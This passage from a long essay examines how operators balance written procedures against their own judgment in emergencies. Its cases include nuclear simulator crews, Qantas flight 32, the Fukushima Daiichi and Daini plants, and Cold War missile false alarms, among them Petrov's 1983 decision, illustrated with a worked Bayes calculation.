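| A return to the first step unless steam pressure was "stable or increasing" | Whether their own cooling explained the fall in pressure | 5 of the 6 crews with falling pressure decided that it did, and went on |
| A note that they might need to start emergency injection "if conditions degrade" | Whether more water was worth a possible delay in restoring feedwater | Most waited until they reached a more explicit rule |
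| Steps that would cut off the feedwater they had just restored | Which steps no longer made sense | Most recognised that they should skip them |

The better crews looked for information that no step required and tried to explain all the signs together. They also considered whether the procedure was achieving what they needed. Three crews in the first emergency replaced an implausible explanation with a better one, and each time the better one came from a different person, much as in Woods's earlier simulator study.

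The crews were cautious about acting outside the procedures. Ten of the 11 thought of closing a valve that might isolate the leaking system. Six closed it right away, one because it could reopen the valve if necessary. Four waited, mostly because they had no written guidance. Roth and colleagues report that crews considered whether they needed the equipment, could undo the action, had another way to do the same job, and had another procedure that supported the action.

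In each scenario, at least one crew had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. The study shows that detailed procedures can leave serious gaps, but not how often, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to expose such gaps. Every crew had procedures, so the study also cannot show how much the procedures helped.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. The main account of what followed is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

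About four minutes after take-off, the pilots heard two bangs. A turbine disc in the inner left engine had burst. One piece went through the left wing and a fuel tank and cut wires inside the wing. Another cut wires in the aircraft's belly, including backups for some of the systems already affected.

The aircraft's monitoring computer displays each fault with the steps for dealing with it. It first showed an overheating engine, then a long series of messages about other systems. The captain flew the aircraft while the first officer worked through the steps, a division of work that had failed on Air France 447.

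Following the instructions, the pilots shut down the engine and tried to discharge both of its fire extinguishers. They repeated the procedure for each but never received confirmation that either had worked. They then discussed whether to return immediately, climb or circle. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle while they dealt with the messages, and kept reviewing that decision. Three additional pilots in the cockpit, two of them there for a training exercise, helped.

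The additional pilots used a laptop to work out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. They entered nine failed systems and the maximum normal landing weight, and the program returned "no result". They tried again with the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the program showed they could stop with 100 metres to spare. The heavier aircraft appeared to need less runway because the program applied its safety margin once for each failed system at or below the maximum weight, but only once in total above it. The manufacturer later calculated that the aircraft could have stopped with 1,700 metres to spare under full braking. If the crew had accepted the first answer, they might have ruled out a suitable runway.

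The crew checked that they could control the aircraft at landing speeds, then landed safely. But fuel was leaking from the left wing, and the outer left engine would not shut down. The airline's manual left the captain to choose between a rapid evacuation and a slower exit by stairs. He chose stairs on the right-hand side, with the option of evacuating if conditions worsened. The ATSB thought this was probably the safest choice, since evacuations often injure some passengers.

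The investigators concluded that the crew had followed standard procedures and worked well as a team. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later put more emphasis on a change in his own thinking. He recalled that he stopped trying to track everything that had failed and instead asked which systems still worked and whether they were enough to land. He also recalled not following instructions to move fuel between tanks because he did not trust the damaged fuel system.

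These accounts are compatible. The crew learned what had failed by working through the messages, then checked before landing whether what remained was enough. De Crespigny's question is useful in a novel emergency because a crew can answer it without knowing the cause. However, how much the question contributed to the safe landing is unclear. The aircraft remained controllable in later simulations, so a crew that never asked the question might also have landed it.

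### Memorised actions and read-and-do lists

The Qantas crew had time to read instructions, but the pilots of US Airways 1549 had too little time to finish their engine-failure checklist. Because some emergencies leave so little time, pilots memorise the first actions for certain ones. With a read-and-do list, by contrast, they read each step and then carry it out.

Memorised actions are fast, but pilots have to recognise the situation and recall the right response under stress. They may fall back on a well-practised drill when it is the wrong one. Reading a checklist is slower and occupies one person's attention, but it gives a colleague more chance to catch a mistake. Neither Johnston nor the surgical trial compared the two methods. It seems sensible to memorise actions that cannot wait and do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, such as putting on an oxygen mask in smoke. Shutting down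 an engine can usually wait until a second pilot has confirmed which one has failed.

Airlines have reduced the need for diagnosis in their checklists for electrical smoke. Johnston reports that the Boeing 707 checklist in the 1960s had five pages of technical troubleshooting. The first 737 version had two pages, and a later one had a single page that emphasised landing as soon as possible. A crew near an airport doesn't need to find the faulty wire, but a crew far out over an ocean might need to.

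Johnston also presented a general checklist for system malfunctions. The pilots first decide who will fly, then identify the problem and check it with each other. They divide the other tasks, check the circuit breakers and consider the consequences, including limits on time and fuel, before switching anything off. It could help with an unforeseen fault because it organises the crew's work without assuming a cause. Johnston gave no test results for the checklist.

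### Compliance and discretion

Roth and colleagues describe two opposing views of emergency procedures. One is that operators only need to understand the steps and carry them out. The best argument for this view is that the procedure writers had time to analyse the emergency and consult specialists, while the crew must rely on imperfect memories with alarms ringing. The surgical teams missed nearly a quarter of the key steps without a checklist. A shared procedure also helps colleagues notice a mistake.

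Discretion can also go badly wrong. Two of the nuclear crews misdiagnosed a leaking relief valve, as the operators at Three Mile Island had. They thought, plausibly but wrongly, that their own cooling had caused the fall in pressure, and decided against starting emergency injection.

On the other view, operators still have to diagnose and plan for themselves. The best argument for this is that procedure writers cannot foresee every combination of faults, and a step that is right in the situation they had in mind can do harm in another. Strict compliance would have sent some of the nuclear crews back to the start of a procedure and caused others to lose their feedwater again. The guidance behind the procedures also said that operators would need "some judgment" when they returned to an earlier procedure. Most crews did not recognise that they could choose when to start emergency injection,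 which suggests that people trained to comply may not notice when they have a choice.

For a familiar emergency with a known diagnosis, the evidence favours following the checklist, and the randomised trial is much stronger evidence for this than any single rescue could be. In a novel emergency, strict compliance is riskier, but abandoning the procedure would also mean losing the steps that still apply. Most of the nuclear crews kept working through their procedures while they looked for what the procedures didn't cover. This is easier for four or five people in a control room, or five pilots in a cockpit, than for someone working alone, who has to stop one job to do the other.

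## Fukushima: plant managers beyond the accident manuals

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and within an hour a tsunami flooded nearly all its emergency generators. Like the crews in Roth and colleagues' simulator, the operators faced an emergency that their procedures did not fully cover, but they had also lost most of their instruments. Three of the six reactors had been running, and all three melted down.

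Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, had four running reactors. The same earthquake and tsunami badly damaged it, but its staff shut down all four safely. Both plants belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

### A control room without power

*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of a government inquiry by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, gives the most detailed account of the first day at Daiichi. The operators of Units 1 and 2, who shared a control room, lost their alarms, their gauges and most of their lights. They read their emergency procedures by torchlight and found nothing they could apply directly. The procedures were written only for accidents that began inside the plant, and for operators with working gauges and controls.

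Masao Yoshida, the plant's superintendent, directed the response from an emergency centre in a separate building. The centre normally received live data from every reactor, but that system had also failed, so the control rooms reported by telephone. When Yoshida heard that the power had gone, he could not think of anything to do, so he sent the government the legally required notice. He then made restoring the gauges the first priority. The plant had no spare batteries for this, so staff took some from buses.

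### The isolation condenser

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor by passing its steam through a tank of cold water. It needs no pump, but its valves have to be open. Yoshida had expected to rely on it if a tsunami disabled the seawater pumps.

Before the tsunami, the operators had been controlling the condenser by opening and closing one valve, and afterwards they could not remember whether they had left it open or closed. A safety circuit also closed all the valves if it lost power. The Investigation Committee and the Science Council of Japan (2017) both concluded that the valves had closed completely or almost completely.

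For more than two and a half hours, nobody thought of the safety circuit. The committee later asked TEPCO staff whether, in general, the valves that seal off a reactor's containment close or stay open if the power fails. They all said the valves would close. They had the knowledge they needed but did not think of it that afternoon.

The control room gradually worked out that the condenser had failed. The emergency centre received much of the same information and went on believing that it was running:

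| Time on 11 March | Evidence | Control room | Emergency centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:42–4:56 p.m. | The water level fell 60 cm | Suspected that the condenser was not working | Calculated that the fuel would be exposed in about an hour, but did not connect this with the condenser |
| 5:50 p.m. | High radiation at the door of the reactor building | Turned back without checking the condenser's tank | Did not connect this with the condenser either |
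| 6:18 p.m. | Lamps came back on and showed two valves closed | Suspected the safety circuit, and opened both valves | Heard that the valves were open, and thought the condenser was running |
| 6:25 p.m. | Very little steam came out | Feared that the tank was low on water, and closed one valve again | Did not learn that the valve was closed |
| 9:30 p.m. | The operators reopened the valve, and the sound of steam soon stopped | Concluded that the condenser was not working normally | Did not ask whether the valve had been closed |

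The shift supervisor recalled telephoning the centre to say that there was little steam and that the condenser was not working. The man who took the call remembered hearing only that the tank might need more water, which he thought the operators could easily add. The supervisor did not remember saying outright that he had closed the valve.

Yoshida realised his mistake only at about 11:50 p.m., when a gauge showed that the pressure in Unit 1's containment was above its permitted maximum. This was a fixation error, like the one at Three Mile Island, but at Fukushima the people with the better diagnosis failed to communicate it to those with the authority to send help.

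The committee acknowledged that the mistakes were easier to see in hindsight. Yoshida's staff were following six reactors, and until about 10 p.m. they were more worried about Unit 2, whose water level they could not read. A faulty gauge also showed Unit 1's fuel still under water at 9:19 p.m. These problems explain the confusion, but not why the centre ignored its own engineers' calculation at 5:15 p.m.

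### Fire engines that nobody was responsible for

Correcting the mistake would probably not have saved the condenser, because the operators could not reach or power the valves inside the containment. But it would have shown that Unit 1 urgently needed water from somewhere else.

Yoshida had already told his staff, at 5:12 p.m., to consider pumping water into the reactors with fire engines, a method not in the accident manuals. None of the emergency centre's 12 teams took on the task. The firefighting team's job was to put out fires, the operations team looked after the pipes indoors, and the recovery team repaired broken equipment.

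Nobody began preparing until about 2 a.m. None of TEPCO's employees at the plant could operate a fire engine, so they had to ask a contractor. The first search party could not find the inlet on the building, which was hidden behind a shutter frame that the tsunami had bent. Steady pumping began at 5:46 a.m., more than 14 hours after the power failed.

Pumping earlier would have required another improvisation. At 8:07 p.m. the pressure in the reactor was about eight times what a fire engine could overcome, so staff would first have had to open relief valves, using enough batteries to supply 120 volts. The Investigation Committee thought they could have collected enough from vehicles on the site. It also thought that earlier pumping might have slowed the damage, but would not say that pumping would have prevented it. Yoshida's idea was sound, but he needed to assign someone to carry it out.

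### Venting Unit 1

Just after midnight, Yoshida ordered his staff to prepare to vent Units 1 and 2. Venting, which TEPCO had never done, releases radioactive steam to keep the containment from bursting.

The manual identified the valves to open, but it was written for operators who could open them by pressing buttons. Without power, staff had to find out where each valve was and whether anyone could turn it by hand. During aftershocks, they searched for drawings in an office building closed because of earthquake damage.

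They first considered venting through a filter system, but thought the pressure would probably damage it. Of the two remaining routes, they chose the one that passed the steam through a pool of water, which would capture over 99% of the radioactive iodine.

They also had to decide which reactor to vent first. Operators waded into the basement of Unit 2 and heard a faint metallic noise that might have been its emergency cooling pump. They then compared two gauges upstairs and found that the pressure was higher at the pump's outlet than in the reactor, which meant the pump was running. Yoshida therefore decided to vent Unit 1 first.

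In Tokyo, a TEPCO managing director who was about to announce the venting still thought Unit 1's condenser was working and Unit 2 was in more danger. Officials at the press conference had different information and could not tell who was right, so they announced that TEPCO would vent a reactor but did not say which one.

Prime Minister Naoto Kan and TEPCO's president had agreed to the venting, but headquarters asked the plant to wait until after the announcement at about 3 a.m. The request probably caused little delay, because staff were still working out how to open the valves. When the plant had still not vented by dawn, some officials suspected that it was hesitating, though the committee found no evidence of this. The industry minister formally ordered the venting at 6:50 a.m., and Kan arrived by helicopter at 7:11 to tell Yoshida to hurry.

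After 9 a.m., workers opened one valve by hand, but radiation forced the next team back. The pressure fell at about 2:30 p.m., a sign that the venting had worked. At 3:36 p.m. hydrogen, probably from the damaged core, blew the top off the reactor building. In its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), the committee blamed the mistake about the condenser for delaying both the water injection and the venting, but said it was too early to judge whether faster action could have prevented the explosion.

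### The order to stop the seawater

By 2:53 p.m. on 12 March, the fire engines had used up the fresh water available for Unit 1. Yoshida had decided at about noon to switch to seawater when the fresh water ran out. The sea was too far away and too far below the reactor for the fire engines to pump from, but workers had found a pit full of water left by the tsunami.

Seawater can ruin a reactor, and critics accused TEPCO of hesitating for that reason. In *The Decision to Inject Seawater*, TEPCO replies that it had no other choice once the fresh water ran out. According to *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, TEPCO's president approved the preparations. The hoses were almost ready when the explosion damaged them and injured five workers. The crew started again amid radioactive debris and began pumping that evening.

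A senior TEPCO executive then told Yoshida to stop pumping seawater because the prime minister's office had not yet approved it. According to The Japan Times (2011), Yoshida told his workers to ignore the order he was about to give, then ordered them to stop, and they kept pumping.

It remains unclear how far the order reflected Kan's wishes. According to The Japan Times (2014), the executive had heard Kan's concern that seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction, but Kan said he never told TEPCO to stop. The chief cabinet secretary said at a Prime Minister's Office press conference that he and Kan had learned of the supposed interruption only long afterwards. The executive may therefore have guessed what Kan wanted.

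Yoshida had good reasons to keep injecting seawater. The reactor needed cooling, he had no other water, and the executive objected to the lack of approval, not to any harm from the seawater. The benefit of the injection is less certain than his reputation suggests, because TEPCO later found that some of the water from the fire engines had leaked into other pipes before reaching the reactors.

His deception also meant that headquarters was wrong about Unit 1's cooling for the second time in two days. *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2011) reports that TEPCO told the public the pumping had stopped, and corrected this only on 26 May, after questioning Yoshida. An open refusal would have kept everyone informed, but might have started an argument he had no time for. The order itself fits organisations' tendency to centralise control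 under threat.

### Disputed testimony

The government inquiry interviewed Yoshida 13 times between July and November 2011, according to The Irish Times. He died in July 2013. The government had kept the 400-page transcript secret at his request but decided to release it after newspapers published parts of it, Japan Today reported.

The most bitter dispute concerned 15 March, when about 650 workers left Daiichi for Daini. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper, which had obtained the transcript of Yoshida's testimony, published *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident as Told by Plant Manager Masao Yoshida* (2014) and reported that the workers had left against his orders. In the transcript, Yoshida says he had meant them to move somewhere safer near the plant, but that on reflection going to Daini made more sense. On 11 September 2014, the day the government released the testimony, the newspaper withdrew its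 report.

The transcript therefore describes a misunderstood instruction, not desertion. It is still one man's memory, recorded at least four months later by people investigating his decisions. His account of the condenser is more reliable than some other parts of his testimony because notes and telephone records from that night support it.

### Restoring the cooling at Daini

Daini kept one of its four outside power lines, so its operators could read their instruments and pump water into the reactors. But the tsunami had flooded seven of the eight buildings that passed the reactors' heat to the sea. Without those buildings, the pools of water inside the containments would slowly boil, and the pressure would rise until staff had to vent.

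According to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, which draws on interviews with the people involved, the superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, needed to know what had been damaged but was afraid that another tsunami would kill anyone he sent to look. He began writing the time and strength of each aftershock on a whiteboard, where everyone in the room could see that the gaps between them were getting longer. At 10 p.m., with a tsunami warning still in force, he sent out four teams of ten.

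The whiteboard let his staff judge the danger for themselves instead of relying on his assurance. It did not prove they were safe, since longer gaps between aftershocks do not rule out a large one.

The teams found one building intact, at Unit 3, and suggested running cables from its power supply to the other three reactors. Masuda refused because an overload could have disabled the plant's only working cooling system. Instead, 200 people laid nine kilometres of cable, weighing about 45 tonnes, in 30 hours. Much of it ran from a building 800 metres away.

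Masuda had also ordered replacement motors from around the country. His team originally planned to reconnect Unit 2 first, but switched to Unit 1 when the pressure there began to rise faster. When the motors arrived, TEPCO's staff could not lift them off the truck and, like their colleagues at Daiichi, had to ask contractors for help. The team restored cooling to Unit 1 just after 1 a.m. on 14 March, about two hours before they would have had to vent it.

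### Acting in order to learn

The *Harvard Business Review* article on Daini says the plant's staff "acted their way toward sense", much as a physician may prescribe a drug partly to test a diagnosis. Masuda similarly said he would understand a problem, choose a response, give instructions and then start again.

The operators at Daiichi also acted to learn when they opened the condenser's valves and looked for steam. They saw little, so they learned that the condenser was not working properly, but not why, because an empty tank and closed valves further inside would have looked the same from outside. A test is most useful when the competing explanations predict different results. The operators first suspected the tank, and shut the condenser down because they feared that uncooled steam would burst its pipes. A few hours later they read that the tank held enough water for several hours, so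 they changed their explanation and tried again.

It is also much safer when the action can be undone. At Unit 3 in the early hours of 13 March, operators worried that an emergency pump was running too slowly and switched it off. They expected to inject water another way, but they could not lower the reactor's pressure far enough, and the batteries they needed were running down. The reactor received no water for more than six hours.

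Staff at Daini checked that a new water source worked before they gave up the old one, according to *Wrap-up and Recommendations* by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. Masuda followed the same principle when he refused to experiment with Unit 3's power supply.

Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Seawater would probably ruin Unit 1, but by the time Yoshida used it, the core had gone most of a day with almost no cooling. He had much more to lose by waiting for fresh water than by injecting seawater.

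### How much leadership explains

Gulati (2014), in *How the other Fukushima plant survived*, credits Masuda's leadership, especially his focus on keeping the reactors cool and their structures intact. Nakanishi (2022), in *The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA*, emphasises how well the staff made sense of events and how safe they felt to speak up. Both began with a plant they knew had survived, so it would have been easy to find good qualities in the way people ran it. Conditions at the two plants were also very different:

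| | Daiichi | Daini |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors running before the earthquake | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Outside power afterwards | None | One line |
| Instruments | Lost at Units 1 and 2, working at Unit 3 | Working |
| Explosions | Units 1, 3 and 4 | None |
| Staff | 69 at the lowest point | About 400 |
| Outside interference | A ministerial order, a visit by the prime minister and an order to stop the seawater | No comparable orders reported |

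Some of these differences partly resulted from how the accident developed. For example, Daiichi lost most of its staff after the explosions, and politicians had less reason to intervene at a plant whose staff seemed to be coping.

The Investigation Committee judged parts of Daiichi's response inadequate, even after taking into account that Daini still had some power and that several of Daiichi's reactors were blacked out. It criticised Daiichi staff over the pump at Unit 3 and for not measuring the temperature and pressure of Unit 2's pool until 14 March, although they could have done so with batteries. Staff at Daini reported the equivalent readings every hour.

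This is good evidence that people at Daini worked more carefully, but weaker evidence that Masuda was the better leader. The operators at Unit 3 switched off the pump after consulting only a few people in the emergency centre, and senior managers found out much later. Training and communication may explain that mistake better than anything Yoshida did that night.

Units 5 and 6 at Daiichi, also under Yoshida, reached a safe shutdown on 20 March. One generator at Unit 6 had survived, and staff shared its power between the two reactors. Both had been shut down before the earthquake and so produced much less heat, but their survival suggests that having electricity mattered more than who was in charge.

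If Masuda had waited until morning to send out the inspection teams, Daini would probably have had to vent. Even then, it might not have melted down, because his operators were still pumping water into the reactors. Yoshida's staff had lost that ability at Unit 1 within an hour of the earthquake.

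## Nuclear false alarms: officers who did not treat the warning as an attack

At Fukushima, managers kept believing a cooling system was running after it had failed. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles can face the opposite problem, when their screens show an attack that isn't happening. A real attack would leave them only minutes to respond, but treating a false one as real could help start a war.

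### Five missiles on a new system

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a Soviet bunker south of Moscow where computers searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. Relations with the United States were very poor. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the Americans were preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

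Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. More warnings followed, until the system showed five missiles. Petrov's orders were to report signs of an attack to his superiors, who would pass the report to the Soviet leadership. After about five minutes he decided the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

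Petrov later gave three reasons for doubting the warning, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. He thought it odd that the Americans would attack with only five missiles, when his training had taught him to expect hundreds. He also did not entirely trust the new satellite system, and ground-based radars had not confirmed the launches.

He had good grounds for the second reason. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs. The military had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

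The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack and American radars only about 15, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. If Soviet radars were similar, they could not have detected missiles until at least ten minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection after five minutes would have given Petrov almost no evidence that the warning was false.

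Accounts of what Petrov did next also differ. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) states that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, against his instructions. According to Korducki, he called his commanders and told them the alarm was false. Both may describe the same act, if he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He could not have hidden the alarm, because the computer had automatically sent it to higher command posts.

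Petrov sometimes described his motives differently too. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) reports that he always insisted he relied more on gut feeling than logic, and quotes him as saying, "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." The story reached the West only in the 1990s, through a Soviet general's memoirs, so Petrov had known for years that he was right when he gave these explanations in public.

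### A realistic attack on American screens

American officers had more ways to check a warning. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed data from every satellite and radar and sent its results to three other command posts, which also received some data directly from the sensors. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and the other two served the Pentagon.

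*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they could see. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 about possible threats to North America. If a threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and started measures to protect American forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

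On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulation somehow entered the live warning system. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive posting, and the same attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that it had all the signatures of a full-scale strike. The officers therefore could not have used Petrov's best reason for doubt, which was that his warning showed too few missiles for a real attack.

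NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. But the sensors themselves showed no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. They took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

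### The faulty chip

The alarms of June 1980 were much less realistic. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that contained zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

In the early hours of 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200 missiles. NORAD told SAC that it had detected none, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their engines. The screen soon cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, while a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 from submarines.

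Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different things. The first two reasons resemble Petrov's. NORAD could not have found the error on its own screens because they did not show what it was sending to the other posts.

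The senators concluded that the people involved had correctly judged the faulty data and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. Podvig is more critical in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). He reconstructs the events minute by minute and asks why the alarm lasted 32 minutes. Near the end, when everyone apparently thought the data were false, a Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference. The senators say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous, because the conference also set off further precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

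Three days later, the same fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. NORAD had changed a computer program to recognise the error, but the change did not work immediately, according to a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, published by the National Security Archive. SAC's crews started their engines again. Podvig argues that the officers followed their checklists over their own judgment, and that no checklist let them say they did not trust the display.

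SAC's response was defensible. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack, the bombers would have had only minutes to escape, and the crews could switch the engines off again. But Soviet officers might have detected the preparations and raised their own alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a US defence official could not promise that it would not happen. SAC later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

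One false alarm went beyond the duty officers and reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, recounts in his memoirs that a military assistant woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and soon raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had only a number given to him over the telephone, while the duty officers could compare it with the sensors. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 is closer to the number on SAC's screen in June.

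### Petrov's problem in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once a warning has appeared. The calculation needs three inputs: the probability of an attack before the warning (the prior), the chance of seeing such a warning if there is an attack, and the chance of seeing it if there is not:

P(attack, given the warning) = P(attack) × P(warning if attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(warning if attack) + P(no attack) × P(warning if no attack)]

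The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, or about 3.6% a year. Suppose also that an attack would appear as only five missiles 1% of the time, perhaps because the satellites missed the rest, and that a fault would produce such a warning on 0.5% of nights, or about twice a year. NORAD officials guessed that their own equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but Petrov's system may have done so more or less often.

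The top of the fraction is then 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001. The bottom is that number plus 0.9999 × 0.005, or about 0.005. The probability of an attack is therefore about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice what it was before the warning but still very small. The five reported launches count as one warning because they came from the same system, so a single fault could explain them all.

| Illustrative case | Prior for one night | Chance of the warning if attack | Chance of the warning if no attack | Probability of attack after the warning |
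|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| More dangerous crisis | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Five missiles a likely form of attack | 0.01% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Much more reliable system | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All three changes together | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% | 83% |
| Over a thousand missiles, as in 1979 | 0.01% | 90% | 0.1% | 8% |

Petrov also had to consider the cost of being wrong. Suppose that if he wrongly reported an attack, there was a 1% chance that Soviet leaders would launch their missiles because of it, and that the war would kill 200 million people. If he wrongly reported a false alarm, the American missiles would arrive anyway, but suppose that the lost warning time would cost another 10 million lives. With the starting values, the expected losses are:

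- report an attack: 0.9998 × 0.01 × 200 million = about 2 million lives
- report a false alarm: 0.0002 × 10 million = 2,000 lives

Reporting the warning as a false alarm is about a thousand times better. Given these harms, Petrov should report an attack only if its probability is above 1 in 6.

None of the first three changes in the table would reverse the answer alone, but all three together would. So Petrov did not need precise numbers, as long as he was not badly wrong about several of them at once. In a case like that of 1979, the answer depends more on how much harm a mistake would do. If missing an attack led to an extra 200 million deaths, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and a screen full of missiles would justify reporting an attack unless the officer could check the sensors.

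The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. If Petrov had waited ten more minutes, he might have got useful evidence from the radars, but the delay would have used up to half the time his leaders had to respond.

### Calculation, mismatch or reluctance

Petrov's reasons correspond to parts of this calculation. His point about five missiles concerns how likely such a warning would be during a real attack, and his distrust of the system concerns how likely it would be without one. But in these accounts he never mentions weighing probabilities against consequences, and he could have reached the same answer by simpler reasoning.

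Petrov may have noticed that the warning did not look like the first strike he had learned to expect. The fire captain who left the hot, quiet house made a similar judgment, but leaving was safe under almost any explanation for the heat and quiet. If Petrov had been wrong, his report of a false alarm could have deprived his country of its warning time.

Or he may have been unwilling to help start a war, as his remark about World War III suggests. He also said that the people on the other side of the ocean were probably like him and did not want war, but that belief could equally have led him to think an attack unlikely even before the warning.

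The three explanations differ in what Petrov would have done if the facts had been different. If he was matching a pattern, he would probably have reported an attack if the screen had shown hundreds of missiles. If he was unwilling to start a war, he would have called that a false alarm too. If he was calculating, his answer would also have depended on how often the system had failed, how tense relations were and what his superiors would do with the report.

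Researchers could vary these facts in a simulator with trained warning officers, though the officers would know that no real missiles were involved. To learn about Petrov himself, historians would need a recording of his telephone call or a statement he made to investigators in 1983, before he became famous. The interviews best support the explanation that the warning didn't match the attack he expected, because he could see at the time that it showed only a few missiles. They don't rule out that he was also reluctant, or that reluctance made him look harder for reasons to doubt the warning.

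### Whether one report could have started a war

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov prevented a war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. Petrov was several layers down the chain of command and could neither order nor stop a launch. Officers above him would have checked the alarm, and false alarms were fairly common. Even if the leadership had believed the alarm, Podvig says, it would first have issued a preliminary command that only made a launch order possible, and it would have fired missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He still thinks Petrov showed courage in contradicting a system that the Soviet military was very proud of.

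Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, disagreed about the leaders. He thought they would have retaliated if they had heard an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Some evidence suggests that they were nervous. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. But other documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders exaggerated their fear for political advantage.

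Podvig has the stronger case about procedure because he can describe the steps between an alarm and a launch. Blair's argument depends on how people would have behaved when frightened, and they might not have followed those steps. Without Soviet records of who received the alarm that night and what they did, nobody can say how much Petrov's report reduced the danger.

If Podvig is right, a mistaken report was much less likely to lead to a launch. If the chance was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the expected loss from reporting an attack falls to about 2,000 lives, the same as for reporting a false alarm. But if the leaders were going to wait for explosions anyway, losing a few minutes' warning would probably also lead to fewer than 10 million deaths, so either report would matter much less. Petrov could not have been sure whether Blair or Podvig was right, and even a small chance that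 Blair was right was a reason for caution.

### Arkhipov and submarine B-59

Another Soviet officer, Vasily Arkhipov, has a reputation for saving the world. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, he was on B-59, one of four submarines sent towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships and aircraft hunted it for days and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface, a practice President Kennedy had discussed with his advisers. The temperature on board reached 50°C or more, and the crew knew little about the crisis beyond what they picked up from American radio broadcasts.

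In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to fire the nuclear torpedo, but the launch needed the consent of all the senior officers and Arkhipov refused. The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* tells it this way. People who were there, or who knew those involved, describe something different:

| Source | Position | What he said happened |
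|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Headed the radio intercept unit on B-59 | Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface |
| Ryurik Ketov | Commanded another submarine in the brigade | After surfacing on 27 October, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but Arkhipov called him back and calmed him |
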